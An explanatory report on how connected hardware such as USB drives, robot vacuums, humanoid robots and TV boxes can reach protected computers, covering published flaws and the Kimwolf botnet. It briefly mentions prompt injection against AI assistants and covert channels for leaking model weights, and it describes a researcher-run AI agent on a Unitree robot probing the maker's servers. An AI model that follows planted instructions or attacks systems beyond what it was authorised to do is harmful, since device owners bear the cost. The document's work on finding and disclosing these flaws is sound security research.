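# Robot vacuums, USB drives and other connected hardware as routes into protected computers

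## Isolated computers and the devices that can reach them

An isolated computer is one that its owner keeps off the internet and other less trusted networks. Government offices, armed forces, banks, hospitals, law firms and utilities use such machines for records they must keep secret or equipment that outsiders must not control. Isolation stops the most familiar attacks, in which a remote intruder sends traffic to a machine until a flaw gives access. It protects much less against objects that people carry to the machine, plug into it or leave running in the same room, such as USB drives, keyboards, phones, cameras, air conditioners and robot vacuums. Some of these can deliver instructions to an isolated computer or take data from it.

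According to *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024), organisations use isolated computers to store medical records, court documents, trade secrets, cryptographic keys, and biometric data such as fingerprints. Guri, who works at Ben-Gurion University in Israel and has built many of the laboratory attacks on isolated computers, writes that no regulation explicitly requires isolation. Privacy laws such as the European GDPR and the American HIPAA require suitable protection for personal and medical data but don't prescribe isolation. Owners therefore mostly choose it themselves, although it is less convenient because documents and software updates no longer arrive automatically.

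### Air gaps, segmented networks and home routers

An air-gapped computer or network has no wired or wireless connection to any other network. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap as an interface where no physical connection joins the two systems and data moves between them only by hand, under human control. In its example, computers A and B are on opposite sides of a room, and a person carries a disk from one to the other. The isolation is limited because anything else on the disk crosses with the data.

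Many writers use the term more loosely. Guri also counts "logical" disconnection, in which two systems may share cables but the settings of the network equipment keep them apart. The difference matters because a mistake in those settings can expose a logically disconnected system. Guri names misconfigured firewalls among the ways into isolated networks, and a firewall can only expose a network that is connected to it.

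Segmenting a network protects it less than an air gap does. The owner divides the network into zones and limits the traffic between them, which makes it harder for an intruder to move from one zone to the next. A zone can be as small as a single application, an approach Security Magazine calls microsegmentation. Some owners place a data diode between zones, which lets data flow in only one direction. Industrial Cyber's *New NIST SP 800-82r3 document published* reports that the US standards institute NIST emphasizes segmentation and separation for industrial systems. All these designs leave a path between zones, so the protection depends on the rules that govern that path.

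A home computer behind a router has less protection than either. The router gives every device in the house one shared address on the internet, a technique called network address translation. Ulsmåg, Lin and Lee (2024), in *Investigating the Privacy Risk of Using Robot Vacuum Cleaners in Smart Environments*, used the same technique in a test home in Oslo, where all of a robot vacuum's traffic appeared to come from a single address. Sharing an address makes it hard for a stranger to open a connection to a particular laptop, but it doesn't stop a device inside the house from opening a connection outwards and receiving replies through it. In an ordinary home, the laptop, television and vacuum also share one network that isn't divided into zones.

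### What an attacker needs

A pathway is any device, medium or signal that can carry instructions or data across the boundary around a protected computer. To spy on an isolated computer, an attacker needs a way to get instructions in, a way to run them, and a way to get data out. A saboteur does not need to get data out, as the Stuxnet attack on Iranian uranium centrifuges showed.

The hardest part is usually getting the computer to run the malicious file, which does nothing until then. The security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 sets of malware then known to target air-gapped networks and found three ways attackers had done this. A software flaw let the code run automatically, a legitimate user opened a doctored document or installer without knowing what it held, or an accomplice with access to the machine started the program on purpose.

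Many published demonstrations assume this step has been completed and solve one of the others. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) deals only with getting data out. It describes a covert channel, a way of sending data through something that was not intended for communication. A program on the computer changes the power or device state of a USB port, and an outside observer reads the changes as ones and zeros from a phone's charging status, the light on a mouse, or a radio antenna that touches the cable. The program needs administrator privileges, and the study does not cover how an attacker would obtain them. The phone and mouse versions carried between 0.2 and 1 bit per second. At those speeds, a 256-bit encryption key takes between four and 21 minutes to send, and a gigabyte takes more than 250 years.

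In *Talking to the Airgap*, Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025) showed that attackers can send data by radio into small computers with no radio hardware, including cryptocurrency wallets and a drone, because their circuit boards pick up the signals. All 14 devices they tested did so to some degree. In the main experiments, a development board received about 1,000 bits per second from 20 metres away, fast enough to deliver new commands in seconds. But the attacker's code must already be running on the device to listen, and the researchers treat how it got there as a separate matter. They also note that sending data into isolated machines has been studied far less than getting data out, which researchers have worked on for more than 25 years.

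Even a two-way channel leaves the attacker with the hardest part, which is infecting the isolated computer. *BitWhisper* (2015) describes two neighbouring computers that exchange messages by warming up and cooling down. The attacker first needs a foothold, meaning a first machine or device under their control, in both networks. The paper describes infecting the isolated side as "considerably more challenging" than infecting the side with internet access. Headlines about an air-gapped computer and a mouse, a fan or a heater therefore tend to describe a computer that the researchers had already infected.

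USB drives are the exception, because one drive can serve all three purposes. All 17 sets of malware that ESET examined used them, and ESET found no confirmed case of an attacker using heat, sound, light or radio to cross an air gap. About half of the 17 could only send data out and could not receive new commands. ESET's count stops in 2021 and, as the company notes, could miss some malware, because security firms learn of new malware largely from reports that their products send back, and air-gapped machines send none.

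### Four kinds of pathway

Employees carry removable media, such as USB drives and discs, to and from isolated computers because the owner's procedures require it. The attacker usually starts by infecting an office computer with internet access. When someone inserts a USB drive, the malware copies itself onto it, and an employee later plugs that drive into the isolated machine. When the drive is brought back, it may contain stolen files. The worm Agent.btz got into a classified US military network on USB drives.

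Peripherals are hardware attached to a computer, such as webcams, keyboards and mice. They have a direct electrical connection to the computer, and many contain firmware, the built-in software that runs a device. An attacker who replaces a peripheral's firmware may change how it behaves towards the computer. Choi and colleagues show that an unaltered peripheral can also be useful to an attacker, since they used an ordinary mouse that only blinked. A phone charging from an isolated computer is a similar case, and it has its own mobile connection to the outside world.

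Connected devices are everyday products with a processor and a network link, such as lamps, cameras and TV boxes. An attacker who controls one can try to reach a computer on the same network directly. A device on a neighbouring network may still have a physical effect on the room the computer is in. In *HVACKer* (2017), Mirsky, Guri and Elovici used an internet-connected air-conditioning system to change the temperature around isolated computers, which sent commands to malware they had already installed there.

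Sensors only need to be near a computer, not connected to it. *SmartAttack* (2025) summarizes earlier experiments in which a phone's FM receiver picked up radio emissions from a computer's components, magnetic sensors tracked the fields around its processor, and accelerometers detected its vibrations. In each experiment, malware on the computer deliberately produced the signal. A nearby sensor can also record what a computer gives off in normal use, such as the picture on its screen or the voice from its speaker, without any malware on the computer.

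### A robot vacuum taken apart

A robot vacuum is a connected device that carries sensors around a building. Dennis Giese, a researcher who has taken many of them apart, told Engadget in *With some tech savvy, you can disconnect your robot vacuum* that "basically these devices are like smartphones". *IoT Hacking 101* (Giese, 2023) describes one model with a four-core processor, 512 megabytes of memory, 4 gigabytes of storage, a Wi-Fi module and the Linux-based operating system Ubuntu. An attacker who gains control of the firmware has a small general-purpose computer inside the building. Giese adds that makers of connected products tend to drop support after one or two years, so flaws found later stay open for as long as the owner keeps the machine.

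Some robot vacuums have a camera to help them avoid obstacles. An intruder with access to it can see rooms, people, papers on a low table and perhaps a screen. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the servers of the manufacturer DJI had given one customer access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, including live camera feeds. The access also included the microphones on some vacuums, which can pick up conversations and one or both sides of a video call.

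Many robot vacuums carry a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with a laser. *Spying with Your Robot Vacuum Cleaner* (Sami, Dai and colleagues, 2020) reports using one to recover sound. Speech from a computer's loudspeaker makes nearby objects such as a plastic rubbish bag vibrate very slightly, and the reflected laser light varies with the vibration. The researchers stopped the lidar from spinning, which raised its readings of a single spot from 5 to 1,800 per second. That is still too few for intelligible speech, so they trained software to choose among known sounds. It correctly identified spoken digits, such as those in a credit card number, about 91 percent of the time. The attacker must already control the robot, and a suitable object must be within a few metres of the loudspeaker. To recognise digits, the attacker also needs earlier recordings of the victim's voice to train the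 software.

The room map is easier to obtain, because the robot has to store it. It shows the layout and size of a home or office. The Wi-Fi password is probably the most useful item to someone targeting a computer, since it lets anyone within radio range join the network. Tom's Guide's *Giving Away a Smart Home Device?* reports that Giese recovered passwords and maps from more than a dozen discarded smart-home products, including robot vacuums. Giese could also work out where previous owners had lived by looking up their network names in public lists. Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* reports that one current Shark model stores the password in plain text.

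A robot vacuum keeps a permanent connection to its maker's servers, which relay commands from the owner's phone. The vacuum opens this connection from inside the house, so the router lets the commands through. Anyone the servers mistake for the owner can send commands the same way. Encryption hides the content of the traffic but not the packet sizes. Ulsmåg and colleagues recorded the traffic of an iRobot Roomba i7 without decrypting it and found the same six packet sizes in all ten trials in which the vacuum started by itself. Because it can start this way when the owner's phone leaves the house, an eavesdropper could infer from those sizes that nobody was home.

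The risk a compromised vacuum poses to a computer depends on where the vacuum is. On a home network, an attacker can use it to reach a laptop, but still needs a flaw or a password to get in. In an office that keeps the vacuum in a separate network zone, the attacker must also get past the rules between zones. A vacuum beside an air-gapped computer has no network route to it. The vacuum's sensors can record the computer's screen, its speaker or a deliberate signal, and the vacuum might be able to signal back to a computer that is already infected, but it has no evident way to infect a clean one.

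### AI and the kinds of evidence

AI is relevant here in three ways. First, it runs a growing share of robots. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers, describes designs in which large models interpret an instruction, plan the steps and sometimes choose the movements. Second, AI assistants operate household devices, which exposes them to prompt injection, where someone plants text in material the assistant reads and the assistant treats it as an instruction. Third, AI models themselves need protection, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has the model. However, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) argues that very slow covert channels could leak a short result but never data in bulk.

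The evidence on all these routes comes from very different kinds of work, and people often quote one kind of finding as if it were another.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Product tests | Can someone take control of this model, and what do they then obtain? | Whether any criminal or spy has done so |
| Telemetry (reports that devices and security products send back in bulk) | How common are attacks of a known type? | Attacks on machines that send no reports, air-gapped ones above all |
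| Laboratory experiments | Does a signal or route work, over what distance and how fast? | How the attacker's code would reach the machine |
| Tests on people | How often do people plug in an unknown drive? | Whether a break-in would follow |
| Reports of real break-ins | Which routes have attackers used? | Attacks that nobody discovered or published |
| Standards and tests of defences | What do experts advise, and does a given measure work under test? | Whether owners apply it, and how it fares against a new method |

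## Security tests of robot vacuums and other home robots

Most security tests of household devices end once the researcher controls the device, but in 2020 the security company Check Point used a smart lamp to reach a computer on the same network. Philips Hue lamps take their commands by short-range radio from a hub wired to the owner's router, and earlier researchers had shown that an attacker could take over a lamp by radio. Check Point's testers made a captured lamp change colour and brightness so that it seemed broken, and the phone app listed it as unreachable. An owner would probably respond by deleting the lamp from the app and adding it again. When the lamp was added again, it sent the hub more data than the hub's software had set aside memory for, and the overflow let the testers run their own code on the hub.

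From the hub, the testers could send traffic to any computer in the house. They broke into one with EternalBlue, which exploits a Windows flaw that Microsoft fixed in 2017, so this last step would have failed on a computer with current updates. The attacker did not need physical access but had to be within radio range, and the owner had to re-add the lamp. Check Point notified Signify, which makes the lamps, in November 2019, and Signify released corrected firmware for the hub before the findings were published in February 2020.

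Later tests of robots cover the early part of this route, taking over the device, in much more detail than the last part.

### Ecovacs vacuums and mowers

In August 2024, researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke presented flaws in robot vacuums and lawn mowers from the Chinese company Ecovacs at the DEF CON hacker conference. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later issued a warning about Ecovacs robots. By combining flaws, an attacker within Bluetooth range or with suitable network access could in some cases take complete control of a robot without touching it. Some of the flaws gave access to its camera and microphones.

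Ecovacs' *Security Advisory* credits the two researchers with finding another flaw, in the phone app. The parts of the app that control vacuums and mowers ignored the certificate that proves a server's identity, so someone on the network between the phone and the server could pose as the server. Ecovacs fixed this in version 3.0.0 of the app and in new firmware for the affected models.

Ecovacs made more repairs over the next year. On 8 May 2025 it published a *Security Advisory* (2025) on the base stations where its vacuums charge, which run their own insecure Wi-Fi network. According to CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, the vacuums and base stations contained a built-in encryption key and accepted new code without checking its integrity, so an attacker could send them malicious updates. In November 2025 another Ecovacs *Security Advisory* (2025) announced a fix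 for an exposed serial port and an easily cracked administrator password on the Deebot X2 Omni. The flaw's number in the public register of vulnerabilities dates from 2024.

In 2024, strangers also took over Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in homes in several US cities and used them to shout slurs and chase pets, according to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* (2026). The phone app checked the vacuum's PIN, but the server and the vacuum did not, so anyone who got around the app also got around the PIN. Ecovacs attributed the break-ins to attackers who tried passwords leaked from other websites. If so, each password opened one customer's account. The intruders wanted to frighten people, and Malwarebytes reports no attempt to reach a computer in any of the houses.

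### Six brands tested in South Korea

In September 2025 South Korean government agencies published a comparison of robot vacuums from six brands. *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, a Verge article reprinted by Digitpatrox, summarises the results. A flaw in the Dreame X50 Ultra could let an intruder watch its live camera feed. An Ecovacs and a Narwal model could let an intruder view and steal stored photos from the vacuum. Samsung and LG, the two Korean brands, received high marks, and a Roborock did fine.

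Roborock is Chinese, like the three brands that did badly, so the maker's country alone does not explain the results. The comparison gives a better idea of the market than a report on a single flaw, because the agencies did not start from a product they already knew to be weak. But it covers only six brands, so it cannot establish how common such flaws are. Malwarebytes adds that Giese later reported another flaw to CISA, in the encryption of the Dreame app's connection, and that Dreame did not answer the agency's queries.

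### What the Unitree G1 sends to its maker

Also in September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre examined the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid robot, in *Cybersecurity AI*. The G1 is a research and commercial machine, but Piacente (2026) reports in *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* that some police departments also use it.

The owner of a Unitree G1 humanoid robot sets it up by sending it a Wi-Fi name and password over Bluetooth. The robot's software did not check these two entries, so an attacker could disguise a command as a network name and the robot would run it with full administrator rights. The encryption meant to keep strangers out used the same key on every G1 and on two other Unitree humanoids. The flaw also affected two of the company's robot dogs. Someone who had extracted the key from one robot could take over any other within Bluetooth range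 without touching it.

The researchers also found that within five seconds of starting up, the robot opened encrypted connections to two servers on its own. On 9 September they recorded ten minutes of its outgoing messages before the software encrypted them. Every five minutes the robot sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes containing battery readings, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, a list of running services, and processor and memory use. The robot did not notify its operator of these transmissions.

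The paper's claims about sound and pictures have much less support. The team found software in the robot that continuously captures audio from two microphones. They also found a camera stream, lidar data, and a component for streaming video to Amazon's cloud. They argue from this that someone could use the robot to record meetings and photograph documents, but write that their "limited telemetry inspection" did not let them confirm it. The summary of a longer companion report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), nevertheless lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmits.

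The team recorded traffic of 1.03 megabits per second to one server and 0.39 to the other. Sending a 4.5-kilobyte report every five minutes takes only about 120 bits per second. The first figure is roughly 8,000 times higher, and the paper does not explain the difference. The extra traffic could be video, software updates or something else, which is a reason to repeat the measurement over a longer period.

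A different finding may matter more to an office that does confidential work. The robot sends audio, video and lidar data between its components without encryption, and according to the paper, anyone on the same part of the local network can intercept it. An intruder already on that part of the network would not need to go through the maker's servers.

The team also installed an AI agent on the robot's own processor. Alias Robotics, the first author's company, had built the agent to find and exploit security flaws. It listed the robot's connections, tried to log in anonymously to the maker's message servers, which rejected the attempt, and prepared further logins that the team chose not to send. The test shows that a humanoid has enough computing power to host an attacker's tools. The agent did not break into anything else, and it targeted the maker's cloud, not a computer near the robot.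 The paper also describes the G1 as able to move through air-gapped facilities as an attack platform, but reports no experiment of that kind.

The paper concludes that humanoids need AI-based defences, the kind of product Alias Robotics develops. Its comparison with the rest of the industry is hard to follow. It credits the G1 with having no secret keys built into its software, although one of its main findings is that every unit has a built-in key. The researchers reported the flaws to Unitree before publication. Piacente writes that the company responded at first and then stopped replying, and neither source gives a date for a fix.

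### DJI's servers and 7,000 vacuums

Sammy Azdoufal, who found the DJI flaw, leads AI strategy at a holiday rental company and was not a security researcher. He lives in Barcelona and wanted to steer his new DJI Romo with a PlayStation controller. According to Malwarebytes, he used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, to take apart DJI's phone app, work out how it communicates with the servers, extract the digital token that identified him as his vacuum's owner, and write his own app. When he connected the app in February 2026, other people's vacuums also responded.

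Like many connected products, the Romo uses a messaging system called MQTT. Devices send messages to a central server, the broker, under headings called topics, and the broker forwards each message to the topic's subscribers. Business Standard's *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* (2026) explains that each device should have access only to its own topic. DJI's broker checked that Azdoufal's token was genuine, then let him subscribe to every device's topic.

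The broker checked who was connecting (authentication) but not what they were allowed to access (authorisation), like a hotel lock that rejects forged key cards but opens any room for any real one. DJI correctly pointed out that its connections had always been encrypted, but encryption doesn't prevent this flaw. It protects messages on their way to and from the broker, which delivers them in readable form to every subscriber it accepts.

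On 10 February Azdoufal demonstrated his access for a Verge reporter. In nine minutes his laptop listed about 6,700 vacuums and collected more than 100,000 messages. Including DJI's portable power stations, which use the same servers, he had access to over 10,000 devices. Every three seconds, each vacuum sent its serial number, the rooms it was cleaning and the obstacles it had met. The reporter supplied the 14-digit serial number of a colleague's Romo, and within minutes the vacuum had sent an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home. DroneXL (2026) had earlier praised the Romo for storing its maps on the vacuum and not in the cloud, but the vacuum still sent one out on request.

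The flaw had made it possible to watch live video from 7,000 homes, as headlines reported, but Azdoufal did not do so. He told The Verge that he had tested remote control and live viewing with a friend. By the time of the demonstration, DJI had blocked strangers from driving the vacuums or using their cameras and microphones, but strangers could still access the maps and status messages.

About half an hour before the demonstration, a DJI spokesperson told The Verge that the company had fixed the flaw the previous week. DJI revised this account in a fuller statement, saying that it had found the flaw on its own in late January and released a patch on 8 February. That patch did not reach all its servers, and DJI said it completed the work on 10 February. By the next morning Azdoufal had lost access to every vacuum, including his own. Owners did not have to install anything.

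DJI took longer to fix other flaws. Azdoufal could view his own Romo's video without entering its security PIN, and he had found another flaw that The Verge considered too serious to describe. DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026) reports that DJI fixed the PIN problem by late February, promised a wider upgrade of its systems within a month, and paid a $30,000 reward for one of the discoveries.

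DJI told The Verge that nearly all the unauthorised activity it had identified came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". The company wrote in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it had found no evidence that customer data had been misused. Outsiders cannot check either statement, because only DJI has the server records.

The Romo already held three security certifications, including one to ETSI EN 303 645, the European standard for consumer connected devices, but they did not prevent a failure in the servers behind the vacuum. DJI has since commissioned the testing company TÜV SÜD to try to break into a newer model, the Romo P2, and its phone app. According to DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control*, the 2026 test found no weakness above low risk. DJI's description of the test does not mention the servers.

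The coding assistant allowed someone outside the security profession to do work that had usually required a specialist. This is a single case, though, and the server's fault was basic. Once Azdoufal had the token and a working app, he had no further protection to defeat.

### Shark vacuums that could command each other

Five months later a researcher who publishes as tokay0 described a similar fault, with more serious consequences, at SharkNinja, the American maker of Shark vacuums. The researcher took apart a vacuum, connected to it through a debugging port and copied the certificate that identifies it to Amazon's cloud service. According to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026), SharkNinja's rules let someone with one vacuum's certificate send messages to other vacuums.

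*Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State, who called the vulnerability a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". According to Shuttleworth, it depended on a combination of three weaknesses. Someone with access to one vacuum's hardware could extract its certificate, the cloud accepted that certificate for other vacuums, and those vacuums ran commands sent from the cloud. Separate tests of the vacuum and the cloud could each have missed how serious the weaknesses were together.

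The Shark flaw let an attacker run commands, while the DJI flaw let Azdoufal use the functions that DJI had built into the Romo. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, tokay0 used a certificate from one vacuum to gain full administrator control of a different model and get a live picture from its camera. The same access exposed the stored home map and the Wi-Fi password. Both vacuums belonged to tokay0, who did not take over anyone else's.

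To estimate the scale, tokay0 watched one of Amazon's cloud regions for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers. Of these, 673,816, or 44 percent, replied to a probe in a way that suggested they would accept remote commands. According to Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026), the researcher observed these devices but did not test them individually. Some headlines nevertheless reported the figure as a count of hacked or hackable vacuums.

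It is also unclear how many vacuums carried a certificate with excessive permissions. CyberInsider reports that the certificate on another Shark model with older firmware had stricter permissions, which suggests that SharkNinja introduced the fault later. An attacker needed only one permissive certificate, so the number matters more for how easily they could have found a suitable vacuum to take apart than for how many others they could then have reached. Each certificate worked only within its own cloud region, whereas Azdoufal could reach DJI's servers for the United States, Europe and China.

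SharkNinja took longer than DJI to act. The researcher, tokay0, reported the flaw on 1 March 2026 and heard back on 12 March. In April the company said the report was under review, and in July it promised to finish by the 10th. When that date passed, tokay0 published the findings on 13 July without the working attack code. SharkNinja corrected its cloud settings on 20 July, more than four months after the first report, and customers did not have to install anything.

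### The G1 again, with a key for each robot

In August 2026 Olivier Laflamme published a new study of the education version of the Unitree G1, the G1 EDU. Each robot now had its own Bluetooth key, so extracting the key from one no longer opened the rest. But Unitree's cloud service undid much of the benefit by giving a robot's key to anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking whether the account owned that robot, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). The missing ownership check was the same fault as DJI's and SharkNinja's.

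The attack still required someone near the robot. With the key, Laflamme could make a G1 join a Wi-Fi network he controlled. He then exploited further flaws to gain administrator rights on the computer that runs its motors, camera and speaker. He also found a way into that computer over a local network, without Bluetooth. Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), an article in a Russian security magazine, reports that Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots. A compromised G1 could automatically attack another within Bluetooth range, although Laflamme tried this with only two robots in one room.

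Unitree added the missing ownership check in July, before Laflamme published. Since then an attacker has needed an account linked to the target robot, or a key obtained earlier. According to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree released firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the rest of the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it. He received $6,700 in rewards and praised the company's quick response, whereas the 2025 team had described silence from the company.

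### How far one credential reaches

A stolen password or key can open one robot or thousands, depending on the maker's decisions. The leaked passwords that Ecovacs blamed for the hijackings each belonged to one customer. If the maker's cloud server is too permissive, though, any customer's credential can open the whole fleet. A password shared by every unit has the same effect, and Yarbo, which makes robot mowers and snow blowers, used one. In Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026), Andreas Makris, one of the researchers behind the 2025 G1 study, reports that he could remotely hijack thousands of Yarbo's machines and collect their owners' Wi-Fi passwords. Information Age puts the number at over 11,000 and adds that if an owner changed the shared password, the next firmware update undid the change.

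The need for physical access to one robot hardly matters if it leads to access to the whole fleet. Someone had to open a Shark vacuum to get the certificate, but an attacker could buy one to open. A Bluetooth attack on a G1 or an Ecovacs robot, by contrast, requires the attacker or another compromised robot to be near each target.

The two kinds of flaw pose different risks to a particular computer. An attacker with a Bluetooth flaw can choose the building but can reach only the robots in it, while one with a fleet credential can reach robots almost anywhere but does not know at first whose they are. DJI's data would have helped identify the owners, since it included a floor plan of each home and the vacuum's internet address, which gives a rough location. Makris located 12 Yarbo robots within three kilometres of a major nuclear power plant, according to TechSpot. Those robots were not necessarily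 on the plant's network, but an attacker could use locations in this way to narrow thousands of devices down to a few interesting ones.

Server flaws that affect a whole fleet are also quicker to fix than flaws in the devices. DJI and SharkNinja fixed theirs centrally for all users, but Ecovacs had to send new firmware to each model, and owners whose robots do not update automatically have to install it themselves.

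The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to DEF CON, opened a database of security flaws on 2 December 2026. Modern Robotics summarises its first analysis, which covers 1,134 published flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Attackers could exploit 897 of them over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required physical contact. Among the 255 flaws specific to robots, 167 needed neither a login nor any action by the user. The analysts found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255, compared with 90 percent for the AI software. These figures cover only flaws that researchers chose to look for and publish, so they don't show what share of robots in use are vulnerable.

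### Where the tests stopped

None of the robot researchers went on to attack a computer in the same building. Azdoufal stopped at maps and status messages from strangers' vacuums, tokay0 at a second Shark vacuum and Laflamme at a second G1. Going further on a stranger's network would have been a crime. Their findings are strong evidence that an outsider could have controlled these robots, but weaker evidence that the outsider could then have broken into nearby computers. Check Point's testers got into a nearby computer only because it lacked a Windows update from 2017.

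The flaws also gave attackers different kinds of access. DJI's flaw exposed a camera, microphones and a map, which could help someone spy on a room but did not give them a way to attack a laptop over the network. The Shark and G1 flaws gave administrator control of the computer inside the robot, and the Shark flaw also exposed the household's Wi-Fi password. An attacker could use either robot to probe other devices on its network, but not an air-gapped computer.

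Product tests also cannot show whether anyone has attacked a computer through a robot. Vacuum Wars found no public evidence of attacks on Shark customers, but this is only mildly reassuring. A vacuum gives its owner no record of who has sent it commands, and the maker may be the only one able to check. Evidence of actual attacks has to come from investigations of intrusions, such as those into Kimwolf, a network of hijacked TV boxes.

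## Connected devices in real intrusions

Criminals have hijacked connected devices in bulk for at least a decade, mostly to use their internet connections. In 2016 security researchers discovered Mirai, a botnet that ran on internet cameras and home routers, according to Microsoft's *Corporate IoT* (2019). A botnet is a large group of hijacked machines that one operator commands. Operators often use botnets for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which the machines send a website so much traffic that nobody else can reach it.

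The Kimwolf botnet grew to more than 2 million devices in late 2025. Its operators rented connections from companies that sell residential proxies and used them to get into devices behind home routers, where owners assume strangers can't reach them.

### Residential proxies

A residential proxy is a home connection rented out to relay other people's traffic. The customer chooses a country or city and sends requests through a device in somebody's house there, so the traffic appears to come from an ordinary household. Residential proxies have legitimate uses, but criminals also rent them to commit advertising fraud and try stolen passwords without attracting attention.

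Proxy companies need devices in millions of homes, and the residents often don't know they are taking part. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), journalist Brian Krebs's news site, reports that the proxy software often comes hidden in mobile apps and games. It also comes on unofficial Android TV boxes, which sell for $40 to $400 and often promise free access to subscription channels. More than a thousand models of these boxes leave the factory with proxy software installed, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Who Benefited from the Aisuru and Kimwolf Botnets?* (2026).

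As with a robot vacuum, the software makes the connection from inside the house, so the router lets the customers' requests through.

### How Kimwolf reached devices behind routers

A proxy customer is supposed to use a home's connection only to reach the internet. Home networks give their devices addresses from a few ranges reserved for private use, and most proxy companies refused requests for those addresses. Kimwolf's operators got around this block by setting up internet domain names that translated into private addresses. The proxy company passed on what looked like a request for a website, and the proxy device in the house translated the name and connected to itself or to another device on the local network.

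The operators then needed a device that would accept their commands. Benjamin Brundage, a computer science student who founded the security company Synthient, bought several of the TV boxes most common in the botnet. Nearly all came with Android Debug Bridge switched on. Manufacturers use this tool to control a device and install software on it during testing. On these boxes, it accepted commands from anyone on the network without a password.

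Synthient examined the devices available through IPIDEA, a Chinese company that was then the largest residential proxy service. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* reports that 67 percent of the Android devices with an exposed debugging tool required no authentication. The Kimwolf botnet typically found and infected such a device within minutes after it joined the proxy pool. Synthient does not accuse IPIDEA of working with the botnet's operators.

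KrebsOnSecurity describes how this could affect a household that never bought a proxy product. A guest joins the Wi-Fi with a phone on which a game has installed proxy software. Kimwolf's operators rent the phone's connection, scan the local network through it, and infect a photo frame and a TV box, which remain infected after the guest leaves.

It is less clear how often Kimwolf moved from one device to another in this way. Synthient and Infoblox, a company that filters internet lookups for large organisations, recorded names, several of which translated into special addresses that mean "this device". A request for one of those names could infect a TV box that was already running proxy software, but not the photo frame beside it. Other names pointed to addresses elsewhere on the local network. Synthient does not separate the two kinds of infection, so the total of 2 million is not a count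 of devices that Kimwolf reached through a neighbour.

### Counting the infected devices

Synthient estimates with high confidence that the Kimwolf botnet infected more than 2 million devices, with large numbers in Vietnam, Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. In a typical week, Synthient saw about 12 million internet addresses connected to the botnet. There are far more addresses than devices because internet providers regularly change a household's address, so a single TV box can appear under several within days.

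The Chinese security company XLab had the same difficulty. It recorded 2.7 million addresses and estimated at least 1.8 million devices. XLab also noted that a count could miss devices, because people in different time zones switch off their TV boxes at different hours and the boxes are never all online at once. According to The Record, US prosecutors gave a lower figure in court documents, over a million devices. The estimates agree on the order of magnitude, and the true number probably changed by hundreds of thousands from week to week as the operators lost devices and infected new ones.

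Most of the infected devices were TV boxes. Kimwolf also infected digital photo frames, and the US government lists web cameras too. KrebsOnSecurity notes that researchers at the company Quokka found serious flaws in Android photo frames that run an app called Uhale, including Amazon's bestselling frame in March 2025.

The operators earned money from the devices by selling DDoS attacks, renting out the hijacked connections as proxies for as little as $1,400 a month with unlimited traffic, and collecting payments for installing other companies' proxy software. These need only an internet-connected device, which may be why the reports on Kimwolf describe no attempt to break into the laptops on the same networks.

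### Takedowns and a new version

Kimwolf descends from an older botnet called Aisuru, or at least shares its operators. KrebsOnSecurity first wrote that a different group probably ran Aisuru, then reported six days later that XLab had seen the same server distribute both. *Kimwolf v7*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, treats them as two sets of code under the same operators. Aisuru ran on Linux devices from August 2024, and the group moved to Android TV boxes about a year later.

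Opponents of the botnet took down its control servers twice in December 2025. After one of these takedowns, Brundage watched Kimwolf grow from almost no infected systems to 2 million within a couple of days by sending its software through IPIDEA's proxies again. He had notified 11 proxy companies of the flaw on 17 December. IPIDEA blamed an old testing module that lacked the usual restrictions, and on 28 December it blocked access to local networks. Another large provider, Oxylabs, also fixed the flaw but said it had no sign that Kimwolf had used its network.

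The fix protected devices from new infections through IPIDEA but did not clean those already in the botnet. KrebsOnSecurity reports that Kimwolf disrupted I2P, a network for anonymous communication, in early February 2026 after the botnet's operators began using I2P to hide their control servers. On 19 March, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Kimwolf, Aisuru and two rivals, JackSkid and Mossad. In the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*, prosecutors say the four botnets together included more than three million devices and that their largest attacks reached about 30 terabits per second.

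Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on 20 May, and Canada and the United States have both charged him with computer crimes, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). US prosecutors allege that he ran Kimwolf and that it issued more than 25,000 attack commands, some of them against Department of Defense internet addresses.

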